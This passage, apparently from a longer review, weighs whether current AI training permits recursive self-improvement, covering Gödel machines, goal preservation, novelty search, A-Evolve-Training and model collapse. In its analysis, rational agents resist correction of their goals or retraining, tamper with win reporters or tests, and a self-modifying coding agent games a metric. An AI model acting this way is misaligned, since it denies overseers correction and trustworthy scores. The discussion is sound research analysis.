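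Trial and error has its own weaknesses. If a robot drops a glass, deleting the model that caused the mistake doesn't repair the glass. A system that keeps only small changes that each prove useful could also miss improvements that may help only when many parts change at once. To address the danger, Steunebrink relies mostly on education. He wants people to raise such a system from "baby beginnings", repeatedly test its understanding of ethical constraints under pressure, and make sure its values have settled before it is powerful enough to resist being switched off.

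Besides educating the system, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber give it drives that it cannot delete, though they concede that careful programming could not stop it from getting around a drive by, say, operating on its own hardware. They are sceptical of systems that optimise a fixed utility function, since the function may be flawed, yet part of their own system's motivation is fixed. AERA also has a fixed standard for learning, because it always evaluates models by how well they predict. If AERA is a seed AI, then a seed AI need not be able to revise all its aims, and premise 1 of the incompatibility argument is too strong. The researchers' case rests almost entirely on premise 2, that a seed AI must learn while it works.

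The five rules don't require a system to change its weights, either. A step of gradient descent breaks at least the second rule, since it overwrites weights that the network uses for many other things. But adding a line to an agent's notes file can satisfy all five, as long as the harness tracks whether the line helps and removes it if it doesn't.

### Work on command

Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) make the most direct attack on frozen models in *The Holon System*. They think definitions of intelligence should start from what a business would want from an intelligent machine, which they call "work on command". For example, the owner of a factory system that is assembling product X might tell it to stop at once and start making product Y, while avoiding certain defects and waste. The owner gives it a specification for Y, most of its old tools and a few new ones. The system performs work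 on command if it can respond immediately, using whatever relevant knowledge it already has. The more of this a system can do, the more general they consider its intelligence.

They argue that a neural network in use is a "deployed regression model". It multiplies its input by a matrix of weights that stays fixed, however many unfamiliar inputs it receives. If the task or the surroundings change significantly, people have to retrain it, which takes expert labour and may stop production. The system therefore cannot respond immediately to change, and so by their definition it lacks general intelligence.

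Steunebrink and colleagues designed a system called Holon to meet the definition. Holon keeps its knowledge of the world separate from its goals and combines the two to make plans, so it can replan at once when either changes. When a prediction fails, Holon repairs the part of its knowledge that produced the mistake. Steunebrink and colleagues anticipate the objection that ordinary training also corrects errors, and answer that Holon's repairs can combine numbers with symbolic reasoning and can apply at different levels of abstraction. The paper is an extended abstract and reports no experiment. It refers readers to a book by Swan and colleagues for the implementation.

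### What frozen models can do with a new task

The argument proves less than it claims, because what a network does with an input depends on what else is in the input. Write a frozen model as

y = f(θ, c, x),

where θ stands for the weights, x for the case in hand, and c for everything else in the prompt, such as instructions and examples. The weights are fixed, but anyone can change c, and a new c gives a new rule for getting from x to y. This is in-context learning, as in the earlier example of the complaint codes. Calling this a multiplication by a fixed matrix also leaves something out. In the networks behind large language models, the text itself determines how strongly each word affects the others, so part of the calculation changes with the input.

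Frozen models can now do a good deal of text and code work on command. A programmer can tell an agent to stop writing a report generator and start on an invoice checker, give it a specification and two new tools, and forbid it to touch the customer database. A capable agent starts immediately, with the same weights, and uses what it knows about programming. Steunebrink and colleagues had large language models in mind in 2022, but their paper does not discuss in-context learning. Running a factory is harder because it requires real-time control and may involve situations unlike anything in the training data.

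Frozen models do much worse at keeping what they learn. An agent planning the assembly of Y might discover that part 12 jams unless someone turns it round. Unless the harness saves a note, the agent loses that fact when the conversation ends or grows too long for the model to take in. The note helps only if the agent could put the lesson into words and the harness finds it at the right time. Skill that comes from practice is harder to write down. After a thousand assemblies, the notes may be excellent, but the network that reads them is no better at assembly than it was at the start.

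So the example of X and Y tests two abilities. The first is responding immediately to a changed task, which frozen models can often do. The second is building up knowledge from one task to the next, for which a frozen model depends on something outside its weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), lists systems that adapt their own harnesses during deployment among the ways AI already takes part in its own improvement. If the harness counts as part of the system, premise 4 is false in the broad sense of "learn", although it remains true of the weights.

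The time and expense of retraining also don't show that it can't work. Developers can keep the old version in service while they train the new one, so they mainly lose time, and a seed AI can improve itself slowly.

### What the alternatives have shown since

When a network learns during use, it often gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones, a problem called **catastrophic forgetting**. Steunebrink and colleagues require an intelligent system to avoid this, which a frozen model does only because it learns nothing during use.

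*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) tested several learning systems, including NARS, on a standard control problem in which the learner keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The controls worked normally in the first phase. The researchers reversed them in the second phase, so that the command to push left pushed the cart right, and restored them in the third.

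Every learner did drastically worse after the reversal, and most never got back to their earlier level while it lasted. When the controls returned to normal, performance dropped further because the learners had not kept what they knew from the first phase. Eberding and colleagues found that only NARS did about as well in the third phase as in the first. This is good evidence that NARS retains knowledge that other learners lose, although the test is small and its authors belong to the same research community as Wang. The result is not evidence against freezing, because a controller frozen after the first phase would have failed throughout the second but balanced the pole as well as before in the third.

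*Cumulative Learning?* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2019), a paper by people who work on AERA and NARS, names those two as the systems with evidence of progress towards learning that keeps adding to earlier knowledge. In *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, Thórisson (2020) then set out a theory of how a machine could go on learning about any phenomenon from a small seed. The seed must refer to things the machine can observe from the start, and anything new must share some observable or inferred feature with what the machine already knows. AERA is still a research project under development in Reykjavik, according to OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*, which now also uses the name Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture.

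NARS has some practical uses, often alongside the kind of learning that Wang and Li contrasted it with. Wang's publication list, *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, includes a 2020 project with Cisco that combined NARS with deep learning to detect unusual events in cities. It also includes a 2022 system for warning drivers of collisions, which used NARS with other techniques as part of a project of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

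## Whether a fixed objective rules out self-improvement

According to the incompatibility argument, a seed AI must be able to revise its learning objective (premise 1), but current practice fixes that objective before training starts (premise 3). AERA, which has a fixed standard for learning, is a weak counterexample to premise 1 because nobody has shown it improving itself recursively. A design that can rewrite every part of itself while its objective stays fixed would be a stronger counterexample. Such a design exists in theory, but whether it refutes premise 1 depends on what "objective" means.

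### Four things called an objective

Take an agent that repairs faulty programs. Any of these could be called its objective:

- Its training objective is the reward, say 1 if a repair passes the tests and 0 if it fails.
- Its learned goals are whatever it ends up pursuing because of that training. It might aim to write correct programs, or only to get the tests to pass.
- The acceptance criterion decides which changes to the agent stay. Its developers might keep a new version only if it repairs more of 500 unfamiliar programs than the old one did.
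- Its subgoals are the steps it sets itself during a task, such as reproducing a fault before looking for the cause.

A seed AI needs to be free to choose its subgoals. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* points out in a note that the only way to prevent a system from generating subgoals is to specify every action in advance, which would make its intelligence unnecessary. Language-model agents already choose subgoals with frozen weights and a reward that has not changed since training, so current practice does not prevent a system from doing this.

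Developers do not set the learned goals directly. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. If every test in training was correct, an agent whose goal is to write correct programs and an agent whose goal is to pass the tests earn the same reward. After deployment, the two behave differently if they encounter a faulty test or find that they can edit the tests. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) lists it among the risks of AI that explores and acts on its own.

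The harder cases are the training objective and the acceptance criterion. In a simple search they are the same, because one score both guides the search and determines what to keep. A self-improving system can separate them. It could keep one criterion for judging changes to itself and use it to decide how to train.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how statements in a formal system can refer to the system itself. The machine starts with two subprograms, one that deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method, and another that searches for proofs.

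The designer first gives the machine a **utility function**, a formula for how well things are going. A typical choice is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r is the reward at each time step, T is the last step of the machine's life, and E means the expected value. Proof search takes time and computing steps, so its cost counts too.

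The designer also supplies **axioms**, which the machine may assume without proof. They describe how each instruction changes the hardware's memory, what raises or lowers reward, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. They also include the rules of arithmetic and probability, the utility function and the machine's own initial code. Including the code isn't circular, for the same reason that a quine, a program that prints its own source code, is possible.

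The proof search tries short programs that write proofs. Each program can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record the current contents of part of the memory as a fact. None of its instructions can insert an invalid step. The search proceeds in phases and gives more time to programs that the designer initially rated as more probable. In phase *i*, a program with probability P gets up to 2ⁱ × P steps, so a program with probability 1/8 gets up to one step in phase 3 and up to 128 in phase 10.

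All this searching is for one kind of result, the **target theorem**:

u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(do not switch at time t).

If the machine proves this for some new code before time t, it performs the self-rewrite. It sets a switch in its memory, waits until t, and hands control to the new code, which may overwrite everything in the old program, including the proof searcher.

"Do not switch" means that the machine goes on searching, so the right-hand side includes every better rewrite it might find later. Suppose a rewrite would bring an expected reward of 103, and the machine would get 100 if it never changed again. Suppose also that further search would probably find something better, for an expected reward of 110 after accounting for the resources the search uses. The comparison is then between 103 and 110, so the target theorem is false and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber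 concludes that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, given its utility function and assuming that its axioms are consistent. The machine need not work out either figure exactly. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to install.

In theory, the Gödel machine meets all four conditions for recursion. It can change its improvement procedure, it keeps the changes, it uses them in the next search, and it judges them by about as strict a standard as possible. It can also replace its utility function, but only with one that is provably better according to the old one. So a system can, in principle, revise how it learns without limit and never need to change its ultimate objective.

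A fixed utility function doesn't guarantee continued improvement, though, so a seed AI needs an objective that keeps rewarding greater ability. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. There the machine may delete its proof searcher, along with most of its other time-consuming software, and permanently stop improving.

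The demand for proof is a more serious weakness. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over some good rewrites. With limited time, it must also pass over those whose proofs are too long to find. For the program-repairing agent, the axioms would have to cover the programmers who use it and the faults they will bring, which nobody knows how to write down. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, people cannot do much about it either. That seems wrong for engineering, where developers routinely adopt changes because they did well in trials.

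Schmidhuber had used trials himself. In his earlier "success-story algorithm", a learner changed its own learning rules, and at intervals the algorithm undid the changes that had not led to faster reward over the learner's lifetime. Like the Gödel machine, the algorithm used a fixed standard, but it relied on experience, as AERA does.

### Why a rational agent would keep its goals

The Gödel machine judges a new utility function by its old one because Schmidhuber designed it to. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would come to do the same. Such a system would try to improve itself, work out explicitly what its goals are, and then protect them from change.

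*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates this with a robot whose utility function counts only chess wins. Suppose it wins 100 games of chess a week, and someone proposes changing the function so that it plays checkers too, after which it would win 60 games of chess and 40 of checkers. The new function might value both outcomes at 100, but the robot has to decide with its current function, under which the change lowers its score from 100 to 60. It therefore resists the change. It welcomes a faster chess algorithm, however, and would even acquire more computers to run it.

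Omohundro allows for exceptions in which a system would change its own goals. A very poor system might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals, and a defeated military system might give up some goals to avoid being destroyed. In both cases the system still judges the change by its old goals, and gives up part of them to save the rest.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar result mathematically, for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues drop that requirement and ask which agents would keep their goals. At every step, an agent in their model chooses an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. It can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real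 system could do.

Their example is also a chess player, which earns reward by winning. It types its moves into a text interface and discovers that, because of a bug, a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Whether it uses the command depends on how its designers defined the value of a future.

Suppose the agent expects an average utility of 0.5 per step from honest play, and each later step counts for 0.9 times the one before. The value of carrying on is then 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Suppose too that after the change it would play carelessly and earn only 0.05 per step by the original measure. (The definitions are from Everitt and colleagues, and the numbers are invented.)

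| Agent | Utility function it judges the future by | Value of no change | Value of the change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | 5 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | The one it has now, assuming its behaviour stays the same | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The one it has now, allowing for changed behaviour | 5 | 0.5 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent gives itself perfect scores and then has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep collecting those scores. The ignorant agent might damage itself by accident because it does not see that a modification will affect its later actions. Only the realistic agent avoids both problems. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.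 It can still accept harmless changes, such as code that does the same thing faster.

Goal preservation therefore takes foresight as well as intelligence, and it also causes problems. A realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its utility function. If they meant it to learn better goals over time, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns them. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since random exploration usually lowers expected reward, and then it may never correct a wrong picture of the world. A seed AI that did this could protect its goal at the expense of what it needs to learn. The proof also doesn't rule out an easier form of cheating. A chess-playing agent that would never change its utility function might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

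None of this applies directly to a language model. In reinforcement learning, the training program calculates the reward and adjusts the weights, and the deployed model need not contain anything that calculates a reward. If a model had stable goals and could foresee what training would do to it, Omohundro's reasoning implies that it would protect those learned goals. It would have no reason to protect the reward formula that produced them, and might well oppose further training with that formula.

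### The limits of proving a successor safe

A realistic agent must predict what its modified self will do. If the new version is more capable, the old one cannot work through every decision the new one will make. It could instead try to prove something general, such as that the new version will act only after proving that the action is good by the old utility function. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this hard. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft on self-modifying AI.

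Suppose the machine and its successor both reason from the same axioms, T. To trust the successor's future proofs, the machine would like to establish in advance that

if T proves that an action is good, then the action is good.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that this action is good, then it is good" only if T can already prove that the action is good. So the machine can trust its successor's proofs about actions it could have approved itself, but it has no general guarantee about other actions. If T could prove the corresponding sentence for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

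The machine can verify a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can only verify one with weaker axioms still. For example, if level 5 can verify level 4, level 4 can verify level 3, and so on, the sequence ends after a few replacements, whereas a seed AI should keep improving. Schmidhuber argues that the proof of a target theorem also covers all later rewrites that the present one leads to. Löb's theorem doesn't contradict him, but it suggests that the machine will have trouble finding such proofs for successors that rely on proofs of their own.

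The obstacle limits certainty more than it limits improvement. A system can accept successors based on evidence from trials, without the general guarantee, as every developer of language models already does.

### When the goal is wrong

If a system keeps its goal through many rounds of self-improvement, that goal must be chosen well at the start. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber doubt that anyone can do this. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, they say that human designers and teachers lack the wisdom to build a flawlessly benevolent intelligence, and that a system which proves its changes correct might perfect itself for a flawed utility function. Schmidhuber also invented the Gödel machine, a system of this kind.

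The realistic agent makes this worry more serious, because it would also resist having its goal corrected. But a machine that improves itself in pursuit of a bad goal is still improving itself. The objection is a strong reason not to build such a machine, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

### When the goal misleads the search

Premise 1 would be better supported if pursuing a fixed objective could prevent a system from improving at all. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) showed this happening in a simple simulation.

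They evolved neural networks to steer a robot through a maze from a start to a goal within a fixed time. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four that worked like a compass towards the goal. The evolutionary method starts with small networks, copies and alters the ones with the best scores, and adds neurons and connections over the generations. In one version of the experiment, a network scored more the closer the robot ended to the goal:

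fitness = constant − final distance to the goal.

The mazes contained dead ends that ran towards the goal. A robot stuck at the end of one scored well, while a robot on the correct path, which at first led away from the goal, scored badly. Selection therefore favoured the stuck robots. Lehman and Stanley call such a measure deceptive.

In the other version, a network scored more the further its robot ended from where other robots had ended, wherever the goal was. This is **novelty search**. The score is the average distance to the nearest earlier end points,

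ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where x is the robot's end point, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of past discoveries, and dist is the squared distance in the maze. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9) / 3, or about 4.7. One that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122. Once robots have filled a dead end, there is nothing more to gain there, and selection moves on to parts of the maze that no robot has reached.

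As a control, Lehman and Stanley also gave networks random scores. They ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 trials per run.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 solved | 40 of 40 solved | 21 of 40 solved |
| Hard | 3 of 40 solved | 39 of 40 solved | 4 of 40 solved |

Novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average to solve the medium maze, compared with about 56,000 for the goal-directed search. On the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal worked no better than random selection. Novelty search also did better at evolving controllers for a simulated two-legged walker.

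The hard maze was designed to be deceptive, so these counts are weak evidence of how often real objectives are misleading. Lehman and Stanley do not present novelty search as a cure-all, and they describe one of its weaknesses. If two of the maze's outer walls are missing, a robot can earn novelty by wandering into the empty space outside, and may learn nothing about mazes.

What interests me less than the winner, a critic of premise 1 might say, is that both measures were fixed.

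Lehman and Stanley wrote the novelty formula before the search began and never changed it. They also kept the original objective as the test of success, checking whether each robot finished within five units of the goal. The experiment is evidence against using the final objective as the score that guides each step, but not against having a fixed objective.

A self-improving system faces the same trap if it keeps only the changes that raise its score immediately. For example, reorganising its memory might lower an agent's score by two points this week but raise it by ten next month. An agent that relied on a test suite run today would reject the change. The Gödel machine would accept it, if it could prove the benefit, because its utility function covers the rest of its life. Such a far-sighted objective avoids the dead ends but is very hard to calculate, while the scores a system can calculate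 are likely to mislead it. A practical seed AI would need to change those scores when they stop being useful, even if its final goal stayed the same.

### Open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, take the case against fixed targets further. They argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and possible to learn from. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is novel if, however much the observer has seen, some later output will be harder to predict:

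for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if seeing more always helps:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing random noise fails the novelty test, because a viewer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, it fails the learnability test, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. A series of aircraft designs could pass both tests for an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from them and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in them.

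By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, because the observer eventually learns everything there is to learn from the data. Hughes and colleagues concede that the argument weakens when developers retrain the model on new data, including data from its own use, or when a prompt lets the model combine ideas that something outside it can check.

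Their best example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the program that beat the strongest human players at Go. It had a fixed objective, to win, and it trained by playing against itself, which kept that objective from becoming too easy. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that people could learn from.

Other systems stall when they run out of suitable tasks. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, stopped producing much that was new after about a month. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, would level off once its agents could cross every kind of terrain it can generate. Until then, POET solves courses that direct training cannot by moving agents from one course to another, which supports Lehman and Stanley's point about indirect routes. In all these systems, the supply of suitable tasks limits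 progress, and the scoring rule can stay the same.

Even the definition of open-endedness depends on a fixed measure of error, which Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore what the system produced, invent more interesting outputs, and declare the system open-ended. They argue for a research direction and test none of this experimentally. They also leave open how people could steer an open-ended system towards any goal without ending its open-endedness.

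Chen and colleagues use the term bounded self-refinement for systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator. They reserve "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the criteria of improvement, with no fixed external anchor. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind. The Gödel machine fits neither description well, because it can rewrite its criterion but must justify the new one by the old. A system can therefore be largely free to change its criteria and still be anchored to the earlier ones.

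### Which objective has to change

Premise 3 holds for a single training run. Premise 1 is false if it means that a seed AI must be able to abandon its final goal or the criterion by which it judges all its changes. The Gödel machine keeps that criterion and rewrites everything else, and Omohundro argues that a capable system would defend its criterion.

A weaker version of premise 1 holds. A seed AI must be able to replace its working measures, such as the tests it practises on and the scores that guide its search, unless it works in a domain like Go, where the contest gets harder by itself. A theorem prover's lasting purpose gives it a reason to write a harder practice set once it has exhausted the current one.

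In current practice, people replace these measures between training runs. The conflict between premises 1 and 3 is therefore about who makes the revisions, and it disappears if the system includes the laboratory. If the system is only the model, the conflict remains, though it would shrink as developers let a model choose more of the tasks and rewards.

Current practice falls short of the goal stability that seed AI theory requires. Developers fix the training objective for each run, but the goals a model learns are a by-product that developers cannot identify by inspecting its weights. The next version, trained on different data with different rewards, may learn different goals. A Gödel machine would install a successor only after proving that the change serves its current objective.

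## What happens when a system improves itself against a fixed measure

When a system keeps whichever change scores highest, it selects for both real quality and errors in the score. If the measure never changes, the system can select for the same kind of error round after round. The harm depends on how large the errors are and whether the system's search can find them.

### Picking the best of a hundred

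Suppose an agent writes 100 new versions of itself and keeps the one with the highest test score. The versions vary in true quality around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The test adds an error to each:

score = true quality + error.

The errors also average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent of quality. Both quality and the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

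The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner scores about 3.5. But quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.8.

The agent has still gained, since the average version has a quality of 0. But choosing from more versions makes the winner's score more misleading. With 10,000 versions, the winner scores about 5.4 and has a true quality of about 2.7, so the overestimate grows from 1.8 to 2.7.

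Running the test again will expose this only if the errors came from chance events during each run, in which case the winner will score about 1.8 the second time. If the errors came from the tests themselves, which might never check a leap year, it will score 3.5 again. Only different tests would then reveal the problem, so developers need a held-out test, one that played no part in making or choosing the change.

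In this example, more selection never lowers the winner's quality, because huge errors are as rare as huge improvements. But real measures can contain a large error that is easy to find, such as a way to score well without doing the task. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness, gamed one of its metrics this way.

### Which evaluators can support a long search

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from proof checkers down to a model's judgement of itself.

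| Evaluator | What it does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal verifier | Checks every step of a proof | Someone has to state the problem formally, and may state the wrong one |
| Execution | Runs a program against tests or a benchmark | Programs can pass with faults that the tests miss |
| Learned judge | Predicts how good an answer is | It is only as competent as its training made it, and a search can exploit its mistakes |
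| The model's own judgement | Uses its confidence, or agreement among its answers | It tends to share the mistakes in those answers |

The evaluators near the bottom cover more tasks. For example, a model can grade an essay, which no proof checker can do.

According to Chen and colleagues, the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Near the top are FunSearch, which used a language model and an automatic evaluator to find new mathematical constructions, and its larger successor AlphaEvolve. Near the bottom is an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round made the amount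 of new information rise again. The experiment measured change rather than improvement, but a model cannot improve its answer without changing it.

Learned judges come in between. Language models used as judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but they favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers like their own. In a test of automated research agents, automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers who also examined the code and results found this assessment too favourable.

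The pattern doesn't prove that better evaluators cause the better results, because the kind of evaluator depends on the kind of task. Mathematics has proof checkers and code has test suites, but language models may improve more easily in those subjects for other reasons, such as the amount of training data. The Mirror Loop is stronger evidence because it added a check while keeping the models and tasks the same.

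Even with a reliable evaluator, the loop can become unstable, apparently because the training method can damage the model. Chen and colleagues cite a study of reinforcement learning for code in which the reward came from checkable results. The share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose and then collapsed in the same run, sometimes nearly to zero.

### How A-Evolve-Training handled a misleading metric

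*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a case where a benchmark worked for a while and then stopped being informative. The paper's system, built at Amazon, automated post-training, the stage after pretraining. It entered a public competition run by the chip company NVIDIA, in which participants train the same base model, a Nemotron with roughly 30 billion weights, to solve logic puzzles. Each puzzle requires working out a hidden rule, such as one that changes strings of bits or algebraic equations.

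The system ran for four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight identical coding agents started from the same code. One reran the unchanged baseline to show how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data or a new training schedule. They edited the training recipe, launched the runs, fixed whatever broke and tested the resulting models.

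Another agent then collected the results and looked up the competition's public leaderboard. Finally, a "meta agent" rewrote the search policy for the next round. The policy listed which changes to explore, which settings to start from, which ideas to stop spending money on and how large a gain had to be to count.

Nobody intervened during the four rounds, but people had already supplied and checked the base model, the data pipeline and the code for training and evaluation. Every round restarted from these, so none built directly on the previous winner's code. People had also written a "constitution" that the meta agent could read but not change. Under its rules, the leaderboard was the authoritative measure of progress. The meta agent had to watch for a gap between the leaderboard and the system's internal development metric, and to change its approach if the leaderboard score stalled for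 two rounds.

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (people's baseline) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For two rounds the development and leaderboard scores rose together. In round 3, the agents found ways to raise the development score sharply, especially on equation puzzles, where it had been stuck at about 0.65 and now reached as much as 0.82. The overall development score rose by nine points, but the leaderboard score rose by only one. When the agents tried giving equations less weight in training, the development score on equations fell but the leaderboard score got no worse, so equations could not have been what was holding the model back.

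The meta agent then reversed the policy and asked for changes that might *lower* the development score while raising the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle. In round 4, the development score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score reached 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. The system ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

Shi and colleagues interpret this reversal as the system discovering that its measure was misleading and changing what counted as evidence. That is partly right, because as far as the paper shows, nobody had told the meta agent that equations were a distraction or that it should look for lower scores. But people had decided in advance which of the two measures should take precedence. Without the leaderboard, the system would have finished round 3 with a record score and no sign that anything was wrong.

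Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score held-out, but the system used it every round to choose what to try next. The final score may therefore be slightly too high, for the same reason as the score of the winner among 100 versions, though having only four rounds limits this effect. They also ran the campaign only once, with one base model and one benchmark, and the reversal improved the leaderboard score by a single point.

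The meta agent revised part of the improvement procedure, kept the revision and used it in the next round, so the system meets the first three conditions for recursion in a limited way. But the coding agents did not become more capable, because the model they trained was never used as one of them. The same system has also post-trained Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. There were no human entries to compare at those sizes, so Shi and colleagues claim only that the process ran to completion.

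### When a model marks its own work

In **self-rewarding** training, a language model writes several answers, scores them itself, and then trains on the results, so it needs no leaderboard or separate judge. Because the same weights write and score the answers, training can improve the model's judging as well as its writing.

It can also preserve mistakes. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will write a calendar function that counts 1900 as one, and the function will then pass the model's own review. Chen and colleagues report this problem in reinforcement learning with rewards tied to the model's confidence. Such rewards give too much credit to confident mistakes, so training reinforces the model's most confident errors.

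Even a separate judge can ruin a model if its mistakes are systematic. Suppose a model answers 25% of questions correctly. Another 5% of its answers are wrong but so persuasive that the judge always approves them, and the remaining 70% are ordinary mistakes. The judge approves 80% of the correct answers and 10% of the ordinary mistakes. After each round, the model trains on the approved answers and learns to produce the three kinds in the proportions it saw. After *n* rounds, the proportions are

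correct : persuasive : ordinary = 0.25 × 0.8ⁿ : 0.05 : 0.70 × 0.1ⁿ.

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers the judge approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 32% |
| 2 | 74% | 82% |
| 5 | 62% | 88% |
| 10 | 35% | 93% |
| 20 | 5% | 99% |

The numbers are invented, but researchers have found the same pattern in experiments with learned reward models. If training optimizes the reward hard enough, true quality peaks and then falls. In this example, the judge is very useful for two rounds and harmful afterwards, while its approval rate rises throughout. Stopping at the right moment would solve the problem, but the judge lacks the information needed to identify that moment.

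A model can still improve by judging its own work, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. For example, factoring 8,051 into 83 × 97 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms the result. A model that multiplies well could check its own attempts at factoring and train on the correct ones. Chen and colleagues cite Self-Verified Distillation, a method in which a model started with questions and no answers, checked its own solutions, and improved at mathematics, science and coding. This kind of training may mostly bring out ability the model already had. It works only to the extent that the model can recognise a right answer, so it can't correct the belief about leap years.

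### Model collapse and Zenil's argument

Training on a model's output without any selection, by contrast, makes rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of ordinary text, and a model writes 1,000 words for its successor to learn from, the chance that the word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the word is missing and the successor only reproduces the frequencies it saw, neither the successor nor any later model trained on its output will ever use the word. Researchers call this loss **model collapse**, and they have observed it in language models trained repeatedly on their own text.

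Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, turns this into an argument against the idea that language models could set off an intelligence explosion. Let P be the true distribution of data and Q the distribution that the current model produces. Each new model learns to match a mixture

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q,

where α is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. Each round also introduces a random error, ξ, because the model sees only a finite sample. For the average μ of any feature of the data, such as sentence length, the next model's average is

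μ(next) = (1 − α) μ(now) + α μ(true) + ξ.

The outside share pulls the model back towards the truth. If α stays at 0.1, the typical error grows for a while, then levels off at about 2.3 times that of one round. If α is 0, the typical error keeps growing, and after 100 rounds it is ten times that of one round.

Zenil argues that α must shrink towards zero in any system that becomes truly autonomous, and that recursive self-improvement as its proponents describe it therefore leads to degeneration. To remedy this, he proposes adding a symbolic component that searches for short programs that could have produced the data.

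The mathematics concerns a model that learns to imitate its own unselected output. Self-improving systems normally select which outputs to learn from, and the example of the imperfect judge shows that selection can raise a model from 25% correct to 74% even though every answer came from the model itself. It is also doubtful that autonomy would make α vanish. His definition of outside signal includes simulation results and any outputs that an external verifier has confirmed, so a system that runs its own programs and experiments can do without people while α stays high.

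He replies that perfect verifiers exist only in formal domains such as games and programming. Elsewhere, he argues, a learned judge will degrade along with the model, and the model will exploit a fixed proxy. This warning is reasonable, but he states it in a remark rather than proving it as a theorem, and it doesn't show that imperfect verifiers are useless. A-Evolve-Training improved for two rounds with an imperfect metric, then kept improving with the help of another.

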